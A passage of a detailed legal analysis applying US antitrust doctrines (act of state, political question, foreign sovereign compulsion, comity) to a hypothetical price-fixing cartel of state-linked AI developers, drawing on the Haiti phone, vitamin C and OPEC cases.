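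The court distinguished *Kirkpatrick* because the racketeering law used there punishes the person who pays a bribe, whereas Section 1 condemns the agreement. This is the best argument for applying the act of state doctrine in antitrust cases, and the Justice Department supported it. Under Section 1, such contracts are indeed "declared to be illegal", and American courts often refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

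### Phone calls to Haiti

Three years later, the Second Circuit rejected that argument in *Celestin v. Caribbean Air Mail, Inc* (2022). US residents with relatives and friends in Haiti alleged that Michel Martelly, before he became Haiti's president in 2011, had agreed with phone and money-transfer companies to raise their charges. As president, he issued an order setting a minimum price of 23 cents a minute for incoming international calls, of which 5 cents went to the government. The central bank added $1.50 to each transfer of money or food. Officials said the charges would pay for schools. According to the plaintiffs, the school programme did not exist, $26 million disappeared, and the companies and three successive presidents kept some of the proceeds.

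The trial judge dismissed the case because he would have had to judge the "propriety" of Haiti's official acts. The Second Circuit reversed, reasoning that an act is invalid if it has no legal effect, which is different from being wrongful. A court could assume that Martelly's order was binding in Haiti and still find that the companies had illegally agreed on prices.

This distinction also explains the older cases. Detaining a man is usually wrongful only if the person who does it lacks authority, so General Hernandez's authority decided the claim against him. But price fixing by competitors violates Section 1 whether or not a foreign law permits it, so the validity of that law does not decide the case. (A foreign law that *requires* it raises the separate defence of compulsion.)

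The Second Circuit is right about *Kirkpatrick*, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Rejects Act of State Doctrine in Antitrust Case* agrees. A defendant could still argue that the doctrine also stops judges from declaring a foreign act invalid because it conflicts with American law, a question the court left open. In *Mountain Crest*, the official act was itself the agreement under attack, whereas Martelly allegedly made his deal first and later issued the order to carry it out. The Second Circuit did not rely on that difference, but another court could.

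The plaintiffs had also brought fifteen claims under state law, including one for false advertising because the companies had called the charges a "lawful tax". They alleged that only Haiti's parliament could impose such a tax. If the false advertising claim depended on that point, a court would have to decide whether the order was valid, so the Second Circuit sent the state claims back for further analysis. Judge Newman would have let them proceed immediately. The trial court later refused to dismiss the case in favour of a trial in Haiti, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Rejects Forum Non Conveniens Motion in Haiti Price-Fixing Case*.

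### Political questions and political cases

A defendant that cannot identify a foreign official act may argue more broadly that diplomats should resolve the dispute. The political question doctrine supports this argument only in limited circumstances.

The leading modern case concerned a law Congress had passed to let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth on their passports. The State Department refused to record it because it took no position on who had sovereignty over the city. When Menachem Zivotofsky's parents sued on his behalf, the lower courts held that the case raised a political question.

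Chief Justice Roberts (2012), in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, disagreed. A court must decline to decide an issue if the Constitution commits it to another branch of government, or if judges have no workable legal standard for deciding it. Neither condition applied. The family had not asked the Court to decide the status of Jerusalem. They had asked whether a statute gave their son a right and whether the statute was constitutional, and judges answer such questions all the time. (The Supreme Court struck the statute down in 2015, so the family eventually lost, but on the merits.)

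*Zivotofsky* shows that a case can have political consequences without raising a political question. A ruling about Jerusalem may anger several governments, but a court can still reach it by ordinary legal reasoning. A court can also decide a price-fixing claim against a state-owned AI developer this way, because Congress wrote the Sherman Act and courts have been deciding whether competitors agreed on a price for more than a century. The Fifth Circuit did use the political question doctrine to dismiss a suit over OPEC's oil production in 2011, but that was a year before *Zivotofsky*.

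An antitrust case can still raise a true political question. In *D'Augusta v. American Petroleum Institute* (2024), drivers alleged that American oil companies had lobbied President Trump to end a price war between Russia and Saudi Arabia, and that petrol prices then rose. The Ninth Circuit refused to review the President's decision to negotiate. The Transnational Litigation Blog defends that part of the ruling, because the Constitution gives diplomacy to the executive and judges have no legal standard for deciding whether the President should have made a deal. But it criticises the court for suggesting that a claim becomes a political question merely because it has large consequences for foreign policy. It also argues that the act of state doctrine should not have applied, since the drivers were suing American companies over their conduct in the United States.

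### The licences, the quota and the agreement

A court could rule on the four licensees' price floor without invalidating any official act. It can assume that every licence is valid and that C's government had full authority to impose its quota. The customers would still win if they proved that the companies agreed not to sell below a certain price, because neither the licences nor the quota required that agreement.

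A has the best chance of using the doctrine, at least in the Ninth Circuit. It would compare itself to ESSA and describe its computing capacity as a national resource that its government has decided to sell on particular terms. But Mexico's constitution reserved salt to the nation, and few countries have a similar rule for data centres. A's promise to competitors from other countries also concerned what American customers would pay. If the meeting took place outside A's home country, A would struggle to call the promise an official act within its government's territory.

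The comparison is closer for the capacity cap. If A's government had reserved all the country's computing power to the state and decided how much to export, a court that follows *Sea Breeze* might well dismiss a challenge to that decision. Under *Celestin*, a court should not dismiss the challenge unless the customers' claim depended on the decision being void.

The political question defence should fail whether the suit challenges the floor or the cap. An international licensing regime does not change this, even if the State Department tells the judge that the suit is awkward for its negotiations. The defence could succeed if the President had personally negotiated the cap with the other governments and the customers complained that the companies had persuaded him to do so. The customers would then be asking a court to review American diplomacy, as the drivers did in *D'Augusta*.

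### Drafting the complaint

The result may depend on how the customers describe their claim. Suppose A's government issued the price floor as a decree after the meeting. The customers could describe the wrong in at least four ways, and the table shows how the act of state defence would probably fare against each.

| What the customers allege | Second Circuit | Seventh Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
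| The four companies agreed on a price floor | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| The companies conspired to obtain the decree | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| The decree is itself an illegal restraint | Probably fails | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| The decree is void under A's home law | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The customers should make the first allegation and avoid the last, however doubtful the decree looks under local law. They gain nothing by proving that a foreign ministry exceeded its powers, and trying to prove it would raise the question of validity that the defendants need for an act of state defence.

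The second allegation avoids the doctrine but creates other problems. In its *Mountain Crest* brief, the Department of Justice warned that a plaintiff who challenges only the lobbying may be unable to show that it caused the loss, because the government's decision came between the two. The companies would also claim *Noerr-Pennington* protection for lobbying, and courts disagree about whether it covers lobbying abroad. The customers would do better to show that the companies charged the agreed price before the decree, or that B, C and D charged it in the United States, where A's government had no power to impose that price.

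The AI customers should take the same care with the relief they request. Mountain Crest's lawyers told the appeals court that they accepted Ontario's acts as valid, but their complaint asked for an order ending the brewers' participation in the province's agreement. The AI customers should ask for damages and an order forbidding the companies to coordinate their prices, without asking the court to cancel a licence, lift a quota or rewrite the licensing body's rules.

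The customers can still mention the quota. The Department thought that a jury might hear about Ontario's six-pack rule as background or as evidence of the brewers' intent, provided the judge explained that the rule itself could not be the basis of liability. But the customers may have to exclude any loss that the quota caused on its own. If an economist attributed a fifth of the $600 million overcharge to C's quota, the claim would fall to $480 million a year, or $1.44 billion after trebling. Conceding that the quota is valid also helps C argue that it was obeying a binding order.

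Where the customers sue also matters. New York is in the Second Circuit, which has the act of state rule most favourable to plaintiffs and, since *Lotes v. Hon Hai* (2014), has also used the looser test for a direct effect under the FTAIA. San Francisco and Seattle are in the Ninth Circuit, where both rules are worse for plaintiffs.

The act of state doctrine would be less likely to block a suit by the US government than one by private customers. According to the Department's 2019 brief, no court had ever used the doctrine to bar an antitrust claim brought by the United States. Since *Sabbatino*, the doctrine's main purpose has been to keep judges from interfering with the executive's foreign policy, and that concern is much weaker when the executive itself has decided to sue.

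## Testing a claim that a foreign government ordered the conduct

If the customers accept that Licensee C's output quota was valid, C will answer that it had no choice but to obey. This is the defence of foreign sovereign compulsion, and to use it C would have to prove three things:

1. A foreign government, acting as a government, ordered the conduct that the customers are suing over.
2. C faced a real penalty for disobeying.
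3. C could carry out the order within that government's territory.

The defence seldom works. Rick Rule, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, says in Mondaq's *Chinese Companies Accused of Participating in Vitamin C Cartel Nearing Trial* that foreign defendants have tried it for years "with limited success". The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled directly on it. In a case that reached the Court in the 1980s, Japanese television makers said that their government had made them agree on minimum export prices. An appeals court had rejected the defence, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* argued that this was a mistake. The Supreme Court decided the case on the evidence of conspiracy, without ruling on the defence.

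### An oral order in Venezuela

The best-known case in which such a claim succeeded was in a Delaware trial court. Interamerican Refining planned to process cheap Venezuelan crude oil in Bayonne, New Jersey. It would be exempt from US tariffs and import quotas if it exported the products or sold them as ship's fuel in New York harbour. It bought three cargoes in early 1960 through Amoco, a trading company. In March Amoco told it that there would be no more, because Venezuela had forbidden Amoco's suppliers to sell oil that would reach Interamerican. The refinery closed in August, and Interamerican later sued Amoco and the suppliers for organising a boycott.

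In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970), Judge Wright dismissed the claim before trial. The evidence showed that a commission of the Venezuelan oil ministry had summoned the two producers on March 2 and March 4 and told them to stop. The government worried that Interamerican would undercut prices in Canada and Europe. It also disliked one of the company's main shareholders, who had served the junta that took power in a 1948 coup. When Interamerican sent a representative to Caracas, the minister told him it would be "of great material help" if that shareholder left.

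The commission gave its order orally, but Wright had plenty of other evidence for it. Two oil executives described what officials had told them, and newspapers and the ministry's own weekly bulletin had reported the government's objections. The commission could punish a company by suspending its right to export, and that August it suspended one of the two producers for breaking its rules. The defendants also had no apparent reason to want a boycott, since Venezuela had a surplus of cheap crude. They had urged Interamerican to send someone to get the ban lifted.

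Interamerican's earlier position did not help its case. In an arbitration over the refinery's lease, it had insisted that Venezuela had cut off its oil. It changed its position after seeing a letter from the minister that seemed to deny this. Wright allowed the change, but he found that the minister had refused to authenticate the letter and that his evasive answers to written questions did not amount to a denial.

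Interamerican then argued that the minister had no legal power to ban the sales, and that Venezuelan law required him to put any order in writing and publish it. Wright declined to consider either argument because of the act of state doctrine, and limited the factual question to "the existence of the officer and the order". That part of his reasoning survives *Kirkpatrick*, because Interamerican was asking an American court to treat a foreign official's act as void.

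Wright justified the defence on two grounds. First, the Sherman Act does not regulate foreign governments, and when a government compels a trade practice, "acts of business become effectively acts of the sovereign". Second, without the defence, a company that received such an order would have to choose between doing business in the United States and doing business in the country that gave the order.

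C would like to be in the position of the Venezuelan producers. The Venezuelan government ordered them to stop selling to Interamerican, and Interamerican sued them for stopping. In a cartel case, the government's order rarely matches the companies' agreement so closely.

### When the government only approves

Wright distinguished two earlier cases in which a government was involved but had not ordered the conduct. In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962), a seller of vanadium, a metal used to strengthen steel, accused its competitors of monopolising the trade. During the Second World War, Canada made a Union Carbide subsidiary its exclusive purchasing agent for the metal. The seller alleged that the subsidiary used this position to shut it out of Canada. The Supreme Court found no indication that any Canadian official had told the subsidiary to stop buying from the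 seller. Canada had let the subsidiary choose its suppliers, and the subsidiary was responsible for its choices.

*United States v. The Watchmakers of Switzerland Information Center* concerned a collective agreement in the Swiss watch industry. The defendants pointed out that Swiss law allowed it. Judge Cashin held that an agreement Switzerland merely permitted could still be a conspiracy under American law. He added that if Swiss law had required the defendants' activities, the court "could indeed do nothing".

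In *Mannington Mills v. Congoleum* (1979), Mannington, an American flooring company, accused its rival Congoleum of getting foreign patents by fraud and using them to keep Mannington out of foreign markets. The Third Circuit rejected the compulsion defence because foreign governments had granted the patents but had not ordered Congoleum to enforce them. The court held that the defence requires a foreign order that is fundamental to the challenged conduct, not peripheral to it.

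C's quota is an order, unlike the patents or the Canadian appointment. But the quota concerns output, so C would struggle to show that it was fundamental to a promise about prices.

### What the US agencies accept

The *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (2017), which the Department of Justice and the FTC issued to replace guidelines from 1995, give the fullest official account of the defence. The guidelines explain when the two agencies will decline to sue. They do not bind courts or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find them persuasive.

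The Justice Department and the FTC will accept the defence only if refusing the order would have led to "penal or other severe sanctions". They generally treat a formal statement from the foreign government as enough to prove this if it shows exactly how the compulsion would work under that country's law. They may look behind a statement that is ambiguous, unsupported or internally inconsistent. This test is more demanding than Wright's in one respect, because he asked only whether an official had given an order and refused to examine its legal basis.

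The agencies also accept the defence only if the company can comply with the order entirely within the foreign government's territory. They would reject it if a government told the US subsidiaries of several companies to fix prices in the United States. Finally, the government must have acted as a government. The defence is unavailable if the conduct would fall within the commercial activity exception to immunity, so A could not claim compulsion if a ministry had used the votes from its 60% stake to tell the board what to charge.

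One of the agencies' worked examples resembles the case of the four licensees. In it, officials in three countries urge their producers to cut output together. One government also orders the cuts, with substantial penalties for disobedience. Producers in the other two countries agree among themselves to make similar cuts. The agencies would accept a compulsion defence from the producers that were ordered to cut, but would be willing to prosecute the others. A, B and D therefore could not use C's quota as a defence.

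The 2017 guidelines were still in force in February 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Guidelines and Policy Statements* page listed them among its current guidance. The agencies had withdrawn a different document, their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, in December 2024. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), they began asking the public about a replacement on February 23, 2026. The new guidance could still affect state-owned developers. Cadwalader's memo on the inquiry, *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*, raises the question of how antitrust law applies to joint conduct by state-owned companies that sell into the United States.

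### Comity and the conflict between two laws

A company that can't prove compulsion may still ask the court to decline the case out of comity, based on its country's interest in the matter. For this argument, it does not always have to show that it had no choice.

The modern approach comes from *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976). An Oregon company wanted to mill timber in Honduras and ship it to the United States. It alleged that the bank and others had conspired to keep it out of the Honduran timber business. The Ninth Circuit held that an effect on American commerce was not always a sufficient reason to hear such a case. The judge should also consider:

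- how far American law conflicts with foreign law or policy;
- the nationality of the parties and where they do business;
- whether either country could make the parties comply;
- how the effects in the United States compare with those elsewhere;
- whether the defendants meant to harm American commerce;
- whether they could have foreseen the harm;
- how much of the important conduct took place in the United States.

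The Third Circuit drew up a similar list in *Mannington Mills*. It added, among other things, whether the plaintiff had a remedy abroad, how the case might affect foreign relations, whether the court could enforce its own order, and whether the United States would accept such an order from a foreign court.

Neither court said how much each factor should count. Applying the same list, one judge can keep the case because of the harm to American buyers, and another can dismiss it because of concerns about diplomacy.

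In *Hartford Fire*, the Supreme Court gave the first factor much more weight. The London insurers argued that Parliament had created a complete system for regulating their market and that their conduct was lawful under it. By five votes to four, the Court found no conflict because British law did not require the insurers to do what American law forbade, so they could have obeyed both. The Court saw no need to weigh any other comity factors. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought this definition of conflict was far too narrow. He would have asked whether it was reasonable to apply American law to insurers in London who were following Britain's rules.

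The older lists still matter because courts disagree about how much of them survived *Hartford Fire*. In *Metro Industries v. Sammi* (1996), the Ninth Circuit accepted that a foreign government's encouragement no longer amounts to a conflict, but it still used the *Timberlane* factors. The Justice Department and the FTC also weigh a list of factors before they sue, including whether a foreign authority could deal with the problem. They regard a decision to sue as a judgment that enforcement outweighs any foreign policy concern, and they expect courts to defer to it, so comity is mainly an obstacle for private plaintiffs.

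### The vitamin C litigation

The longest test of these rules began in 2005, when American buyers sued four Chinese vitamin C manufacturers for agreeing on export prices and quantities. The manufacturers admitted coordinating but said China had required it.

China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting the manufacturers. It said they belonged to an export association that the ministry supervised, and that the government had told them to coordinate through the association. The association checked export contracts against the agreed minimum price and stamped those that complied. Customs officers would not let a shipment leave without the stamp. The ministry therefore described the alleged conspiracy as a pricing system that the government had mandated.

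The buyers had evidence against the claim that China had ordered the manufacturers to fix prices. The ministry had not cited any written law that expressly ordered an agreement on vitamin C prices. An announcement at the time reported that the manufacturers had agreed to control their exports "without any government intervention". And China had told the World Trade Organization that it had given up its export controls on vitamin C at the end of 2001.

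The trial judge concluded that Chinese law had not required the price fixing. Three of the four manufacturers settled, leaving only Hebei Welcome and its parent company as defendants when the jury reached a verdict in March 2013. The jury rejected their claim that the government had forced them to collude and found damages of $54.1 million, which trebling raised to $162.3 million. After deductions for settlements, the final judgment was about $148 million.

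The Second Circuit threw out the judgment in *In Re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2016). The judges thought they had to accept the ministry's account of Chinese law if it was reasonable. Under that account, the companies could not obey both Chinese and U.S. law, so the judges concluded that the trial court should have dismissed the case out of comity.

Deference to a foreign government's claim that it ordered the conduct gave foreign governments great power over American lawsuits. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Warns Supreme Court Against Shielding Foreign Export Cartels from Antitrust Scrutiny* describes the institute's brief, which argued that such deference would make it too easy to prove compulsion or a conflict of laws. A government whose exporters profit from a cartel has an obvious reason to say that it ordered the cartel, especially once someone has sued.

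In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Second Circuit. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, it held that federal courts owe a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. Justice Ginsburg listed what a court should examine:

- how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is;
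- its context and purpose;
- how transparent the foreign legal system is;
- the role and authority of whoever made the statement;
- whether it agrees with what the government said before.

The last of these seemed to help the buyers because of what China had told the World Trade Organization. But, as Howe (2018) emphasises in *Opinion analysis*, the Court did not decide what Chinese law required. It said only that the trial judge's materials were relevant, and sent the case back.

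The buyers lost again in August 2021. A divided Second Circuit gave the ministry's brief respectful consideration, examined the Chinese rules itself and concluded that they had required the companies to fix prices. It then weighed the other comity factors and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The companies were Chinese and had acted in China, and the majority thought the two governments could deal with the dispute through diplomacy and trade law.

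Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion-Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) points out that the Second Circuit made comity easier to invoke. Many trial courts had required defendants to show that they faced a penalty for disobeying foreign law, but the Second Circuit held that a conflict between U.S. and foreign law was enough. That makes some sense, because a law can be binding even if nobody enforces it. But enforcement records are some of the best evidence of whether a government meant to give an order, so a court that does not require proof of a penalty may mistake a policy that merely suited an industry for a binding order.

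A law review note, *Divined Comity*, argues that the courts decided the case wrongly in several respects. The announcement about "no government intervention" is particularly hard to reconcile with the result. The majority's best answer is that a government can order companies to agree on a price without choosing the price, which leaves them free to set it together but not to compete.

One of the vitamin C buyers, Animal Science Products, also sued Chinese exporters of magnesite, a mineral used to line furnaces. Those exporters raised compulsion and comity too, but the trial court in New Jersey dismissed the case under the FTAIA. The Third Circuit revived it in 2011, holding, as Wood's court did the next year, that the FTAIA does not limit a court's jurisdiction. The Third Circuit did not decide whether China had required the exporters' prices, so only the vitamin C case produced an appellate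 ruling on what China had ordered, although both cases involved very similar export arrangements and years of litigation.

### Four kinds of government involvement

C's quota is a written order, but C's government could have acted in other ways. The result depends on what the government told C to do and how much choice it left C.

**A written quota** is C's best evidence, but only for what the quota covers. Suppose the quota allows C to sell 1,000 units of capacity a month and the cartel's cap allows 800. C could sell 900 units and still obey its government, though it would break its promise to the cartel. Neither compulsion nor the *Hartford Fire* test would excuse C for withholding the 200 units between the cap and the quota. If the quota were also 800, C would have a good defence for selling no more than that. The customers would reply that the quota did not require C to make promises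 to its rivals or accept theirs.

**Informal guidance.** An official might tell C that the ministry would be pleased to see "orderly" growth in capacity. The order in *Interamerican* was oral, so the lack of a written order would not by itself defeat C's defence. C's difficulty would be that the official did not command anything. In the agencies' example, the producers whose governments merely urged them to cut output have no compulsion defence. If C could show that companies that ignored such hints lost their operating permits, a court might reasonably treat the hint as an order. Otherwise, the guidance is at most a reason for the agencies to consider comity.

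A government might permit coordination by exempting AI developers from its own competition law, or by reviewing and approving their agreement. A defence based on that permission should fail, as similar arguments did for the Swiss watchmakers, who had permission, and the London insurers, who acted lawfully at home. A rule that requires developers to meet and agree on a floor, but lets them choose its level, is a harder case. The 2021 vitamin C ruling suggests that the Second Circuit would treat that as a requirement. A court following *Hartford Fire* closely could ask whether the companies might have satisfied the rule by agreeing on a floor so low that it had no effect.

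If C wanted the quota and persuaded its government to impose it, C did not act against its will. Wright thought that proof of this would establish a conspiracy and bring the case within *Sisal Sales*, as long as the conduct affected US commerce. The Justice Department and the FTC won't sue a company just for making a genuine request to a foreign government, even one that would harm competition. These positions are compatible. C may be free to ask for a quota, but it should not be able to agree on a cap with its rivals, ask its government to order the same cap and then claim that the order left it no choice.

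### Licensee C's defence

C's compulsion defence should fail for the price floor. C's quota limits how much it sells but not what it charges, so C could have obeyed the quota and still competed with A, B and D for customers.

C might reply that the quota determined its price in practice. If the government fixes the amount C may sell and customers want more, they will bid up the price whether or not C has agreed to a floor. This is a fair economic point about damages. It might show that the floor caused only part of C's overcharge, but it would not show that anyone ordered C to make the agreement. C would also still be liable for what customers overpaid the other three.

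C's claim has a real chance of succeeding for the capacity cap. C would have to show that its government ordered the reduction before the four companies met, that the agreed cap was no stricter than the quota, and that a serious penalty applied. Losing its licence to operate would be more convincing evidence of compulsion than a fine smaller than the profit from extra sales, which C could pay and still come out ahead. This is another reason for the customers to plead the floor and the cap separately.

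C could face a territorial problem that the Venezuelan producers did not. A government can stop shipments of oil or vitamin C at its own border, but access to an AI model has no comparable checkpoint. If C runs its model only on computers in its home country, a quota on those computers operates within the government's territory. But if C also rents a data centre in Virginia, an order to limit sales from there would require conduct in the United States, and the agencies would not accept the defence for that conduct.

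C can also argue comity, and the success of that argument could depend on where the customers sue. New York's act of state rule is the most favourable to plaintiffs, but since 2021 its comity rule has favoured defendants whose governments will say they gave an order. The Ninth Circuit has at least accepted that a government's encouragement does not create a conflict. If the main claim is about the floor, New York is still probably the better choice, because C's quota did not set a price. If the customers had to rely on the cap, they might prefer to leave C out of a New York suit and claim the whole loss from the others. European competition law has a similar defence for companies whose governments require their conduct, so C may have to prove the same facts more than once.

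### The documents to look for

Both sides will want to establish what the government ordered, when it did so and who suggested it.

| Document | Helps C if | Helps the customers if |
|---|---|---|
| The quota and the law behind it | It binds C and predates the meeting | It came later, or lets C choose |
| Enforcement records | The ministry punished companies that exceeded their quotas | Companies exceeded them and nothing happened |
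| C's letters to the ministry | C objected or asked for an exemption | C proposed the quota or drafted it |
| Messages among the licensees | C told them its output was not negotiable | C bargained over its share |
| C's monthly sales and prices | Sales stayed at the quota | Sales fell below it, or did not rise when the ministry relaxed it |
| The government's brief to the court | It cites the order and the penalty | It conflicts with earlier reports to the licensing body |

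The government's reports to the licensing body could matter as much as China's statement to the World Trade Organization. A government that wants to look open to competition may have told the body that its developers set their own output. It would then have to explain to an American judge why it now says the government set it.

C should ask its government for a statement from the ministry that issued the quota, with the text of the order and an account of any penalties the ministry has imposed. C should also make sure the statement covers no more than the order did. If the ministry says it also ordered the price floor, but the quota contains nothing about prices, the judge may start to doubt the rest of the statement.

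The customers should look for early drafts of the quota. If the figure in the ministry's order first appeared in an email between C and D, C will find it very difficult to argue that the government imposed it.

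## Why the suits against OPEC failed

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a cartel of governments that agree on how much oil to produce, which keeps the price up. Americans have been suing over that price since 1978, and nobody has won yet. Licensee A's lawyers would cite these cases as proof that American courts leave government-backed cartels alone. But several of the suits failed for more ordinary reasons, and a related case against American shale oil producers is still pending.

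### The machinists' union at trial

The International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers, a labour union, sued OPEC and its thirteen member countries in December 1978, accusing the countries of fixing prices. The union's members worked in industries that used petroleum, and they also bought petrol as consumers. The union asked for treble damages and an injunction.

None of the defendants appeared, but the trial judge held a full hearing, with help from court-appointed experts and outside groups that argued the countries' side. By then he had dismissed OPEC itself because the union had not served it properly, and he had ruled out damages because the union had not bought directly from the defendants. Only the request for an order telling thirteen countries to stop remained.

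In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC* (1979), Judge Hauk ruled for the countries, mainly because he considered them immune. The union had described their conduct as price fixing, which private companies do for profit. Hauk described it as "the establishment by a sovereign state of the terms and conditions" for removing oil from its territory, and so treated it as governmental. He cited United Nations resolutions on natural resources, which the United States had supported, and the clause of the US Constitution that gives Congress control of federal land.

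Hauk assumed much of what he had to decide, because the activity he described looks governmental largely because he used the word "sovereign". A Texas rancher who leases drilling rights also sets the terms for removing oil, including who may drill and what royalty they pay.

Hauk also gave two reasons unrelated to immunity: a foreign state is not a "person" that the Sherman Act can bind, and the union had not shown that OPEC's decisions were the proximate cause of higher American prices.

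### A different ground on appeal

In the appeal of the same name, the Ninth Circuit upheld the result on different grounds. The union argued that the FSIA tells courts to ignore purpose, and that controlling natural resources was only the purpose of the countries' agreement. Judge Choy (1981) left the immunity question open and relied on the act of state doctrine, which Hauk had not considered. Choy reasoned that this doctrine lets a court consider why a government acted, and that OPEC's price fixing had "a significant sovereign component".

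Choy worried about the consequences of ruling either way. By issuing an injunction, the court would be telling foreign governments how to manage what he called their only significant source of income. A ruling that OPEC's conduct was legal would strengthen OPEC's position if Congress or the President later wanted to condemn it. He also found no international consensus against cartels of this kind. Outside groups had pointed out that the United States paid its farmers not to grow wheat, and that Japan had cut production of televisions and cars to keep prices up.

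The opinion depends heavily on the remedy. Choy wrote that dismissal was appropriate where the main issue was the legality of a sovereign act and the doctrine barred "the only remedy sought". Because the damages claim was no longer in the case, he did not have to consider whether a buyer could collect money from a state-owned company without interfering with its government's oil policy.

### Two suits that never reached OPEC

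The next two plaintiffs sued OPEC as an organisation, without its members, and neither managed to serve it.

In *Prewitt Enterprises v. OPEC* (2003), an Alabama company sued on behalf of American petrol buyers. OPEC ignored the case at first, and the trial judge entered a default judgment and an injunction against it. The judge withdrew both after OPEC's lawyers objected, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed that mailing the papers to OPEC's headquarters in Vienna did not count as service. Under Austria's agreement to host OPEC, no one may serve legal papers there without OPEC's consent, and OPEC had no reason to give it.

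Freedom Watch, an American advocacy group, brought another suit against OPEC in May 2012 under the Sherman and Clayton Acts, according to Judge Walton's *Memorandum Opinion*. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the group had not validly served OPEC under Austrian law either.

These rulings show how a host country can protect an international body from a lawsuit without mentioning immunity, though they decided nothing about cartels or sovereignty. The AI licensing body could get the same protection from the agreement that sets up its headquarters, even if the United States never joined the body and the President never granted it immunity.

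### Petrol retailers and the national oil companies

The Fifth Circuit's *Spectrum Stores Inc v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011) is the most useful of these cases for A, because most of the defendants were state-owned companies. Petrol retailers and other buyers brought two class actions. One named only Citgo, an American refining company that Venezuela owned through its national oil company. The other also named Saudi Aramco, several subsidiaries, the privately owned Russian company Lukoil, and Motiva, a joint venture between Shell and a Saudi company. Both groups of plaintiffs wanted damages and an end to the price fixing, and the second also wanted the foreign companies to sell their American subsidiaries.

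The second group tried to keep governents out of its complaint. It did not name OPEC or its members as conspirators, and in places it alleged that the companies decided how much oil to produce. Neither the trial judge, who called this "artfully worded," nor the appeals court accepted it. The complaint recounted OPEC's history at length and cited production pledges by Russia, Oman and Mexico. It also repeatedly quoted Rafael Ramírez, who was both president of Venezuela's oil company and the country's oil minister.

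The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had agreed to run their refineries below capacity. That could have been a separate commercial agreement, partly carried out in the United States. But the plaintiffs gave no details, so the court treated the alleged agreement as a minor part of the governments' plan.

Because the court read both complaints as attacks on an agreement between governments, it held that the case raised a political question and that the act of state doctrine would also bar it. It wrote that any relief would "effectively order foreign governments to dismantle their chosen means" of using their oil. The defendants had not argued that they were immune. No appeals court in these cases has held that OPEC's members are immune, though people often cite the cases as if one had.

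The court had asked the executive branch for its opinion. The Departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Justice replied that the suit could disrupt oil imports, harm cooperation on terrorism and nuclear weapons, and discourage foreign investment. Eleven foreign governments also filed briefs, including Russia and Mexico, which were not OPEC members.

### Drivers and the American oil companies

In *D'Augusta*, the drivers sued private American oil companies and a trade association. A price war between Russia and Saudi Arabia had lowered the price of oil in March 2020, and the drivers alleged two separate conspiracies. In the first, the companies agreed among themselves to cut production, but prices kept falling. In the second, they persuaded President Trump to broker a deal between the two countries, after which the price of a barrel rose from less than $20 to more than $100. The drivers asked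 for damages, an injunction, and the break-up of Exxon, Chevron and Phillips.

In *D'Augusta v. American Petroleum Institute* (2024), Judge Nelson held that the political question doctrine barred the challenge to the President's diplomacy and that the act of state doctrine barred the drivers' second theory. He relied on the 1981 decision for the second holding because the drivers were challenging how Russia and Saudi Arabia managed their oil. The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that the court should instead have used *Noerr-Pennington*, one of the trial judge's grounds, because the companies were lobbying their own president.

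No such doctrine protected the companies from the first theory, and Nelson accepted that the court could hear it. The theory failed because the complaint did not say which companies had cut production, by how much, when, or how they had agreed to do it. The pandemic was also an obvious innocent explanation for any cuts, because it had kept people at home and reduced demand for oil so far that the price briefly fell below zero. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025 (Koenig, 2025, *Justices Reject Gas Price-Fixing Claims Over Trump Oil Pact*).

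| Case | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Relief sought | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists, trial (1979) | Labour union | OPEC and 13 countries | Treble damages, injunction | OPEC not served; damages barred for indirect purchasers; countries immune and not "persons"; no proximate cause |
| Machinists, appeal (1981) | Same | 13 countries | Injunction | Act of state |
| *Prewitt* (2003) | Alabama company, for petrol buyers | OPEC | Injunction | No valid service |
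| *Spectrum Stores* (2011) | Petrol retailers and other buyers | Oil companies, mostly state-owned | Damages, injunction, sale of US subsidiaries | Political question; act of state |
| *Freedom Watch* (2014) | Advocacy group | OPEC | Relief under the Sherman and Clayton Acts | No valid service |
| *D'Augusta* (2024) | Drivers | US oil companies and a trade association | Damages, injunction, break-up of three companies | Political question; act of state; too few facts about a private agreement |

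### The shale case

In January 2024 a company called These Paws Were Made for Walkin sued several American shale oil producers. Similar suits followed, and they are now combined into one case in New Mexico. The plaintiffs say that the producers once competed by drilling as much as they could, then agreed to hold back.

The first complaints gave OPEC a prominent role in the alleged conspiracy. One heading in *These Paws Were Made for Walkin LLC v. Permian Resources Corp* (2024) reads "Defendants Solidify Their Agreement with OPEC". MLex (2025) reports that the producers used this to argue in their defence that a court could not judge a conspiracy allegedly run by OPEC's sovereign members. By April 2025 the plaintiffs were putting less weight on OPEC. They told the judge that it did not matter why the American companies had agreed to hold back production, or whether OPEC was running a parallel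 cartel, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US price-fixing claims against producers of shale oil* (2025).

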